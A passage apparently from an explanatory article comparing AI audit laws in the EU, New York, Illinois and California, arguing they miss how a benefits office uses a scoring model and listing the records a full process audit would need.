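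Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks and which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

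| Law | What someone inspects | What the inspection can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results by sex and race | What recruiters do with the results |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A developer's compliance and internal controls | How customers use the model |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' independence and standards (AB 1405) | Any system whose owner does not ask for an audit |
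| EU AI Act, Commission powers | A general-purpose model and its documents | The decision process of an office that uses the model |

None of these laws would require an audit of the benefits office's whole process, from the first form to the last appeal. If the office replaced its scoring model with a general-purpose model from a large developer, an auditor in Illinois could confirm that the developer followed its safety procedures, and the Commission could test the model for dangerous capabilities. Both could do this well without learning that the office uses an out-of-date register or that the tribunal never sees the score. An auditor of the office would probably discover both problems, but could not determine whether the model would help someone build a weapon. These laws address a different danger, so a clean report under one of them is not evidence that the office treats its claimants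 properly.

The AI Act will partly fill this gap from December 2027. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But each body does its own assessment, and if a claimant's appeal takes longer than six months, the log may no longer exist. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the Act also makes the vendor responsible for monitoring a system after its release, although much of the necessary data comes from the organisation that uses it.

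### The records a process audit needs

An auditor who wanted to repeat the calculations above, and trace one refusal from beginning to end, would need the benefits office to keep:

- the inputs for each claim exactly as the model received them, with the source and date of each
- the score, the version of the model that produced it, and the threshold on that day
- every change to the model, the threshold or the published rules, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it
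- what the caseworker saw, what she decided, her reasons, and how long she spent on the file
- how long each claimant waited, and the result of any appeal
- the results of random checks on unflagged claims
- the vendor's contract and test reports
- each claimant's group, where the law allows the office to record it, with a count of the cases in which it is unknown

Most of this is easy to collect because the office's computers already handle it. It would also let the tribunal review each stage of a claim. The random checks take staff time. At an hour per file, checking 300 files would occupy one person for about two months.

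Data on which group each claimant belongs to is the most sensitive item, because a caseworker who can see it might use it. The office could store this data separately and give it only to the auditor. Without it, nobody could have found that the model flags group B twice as often.
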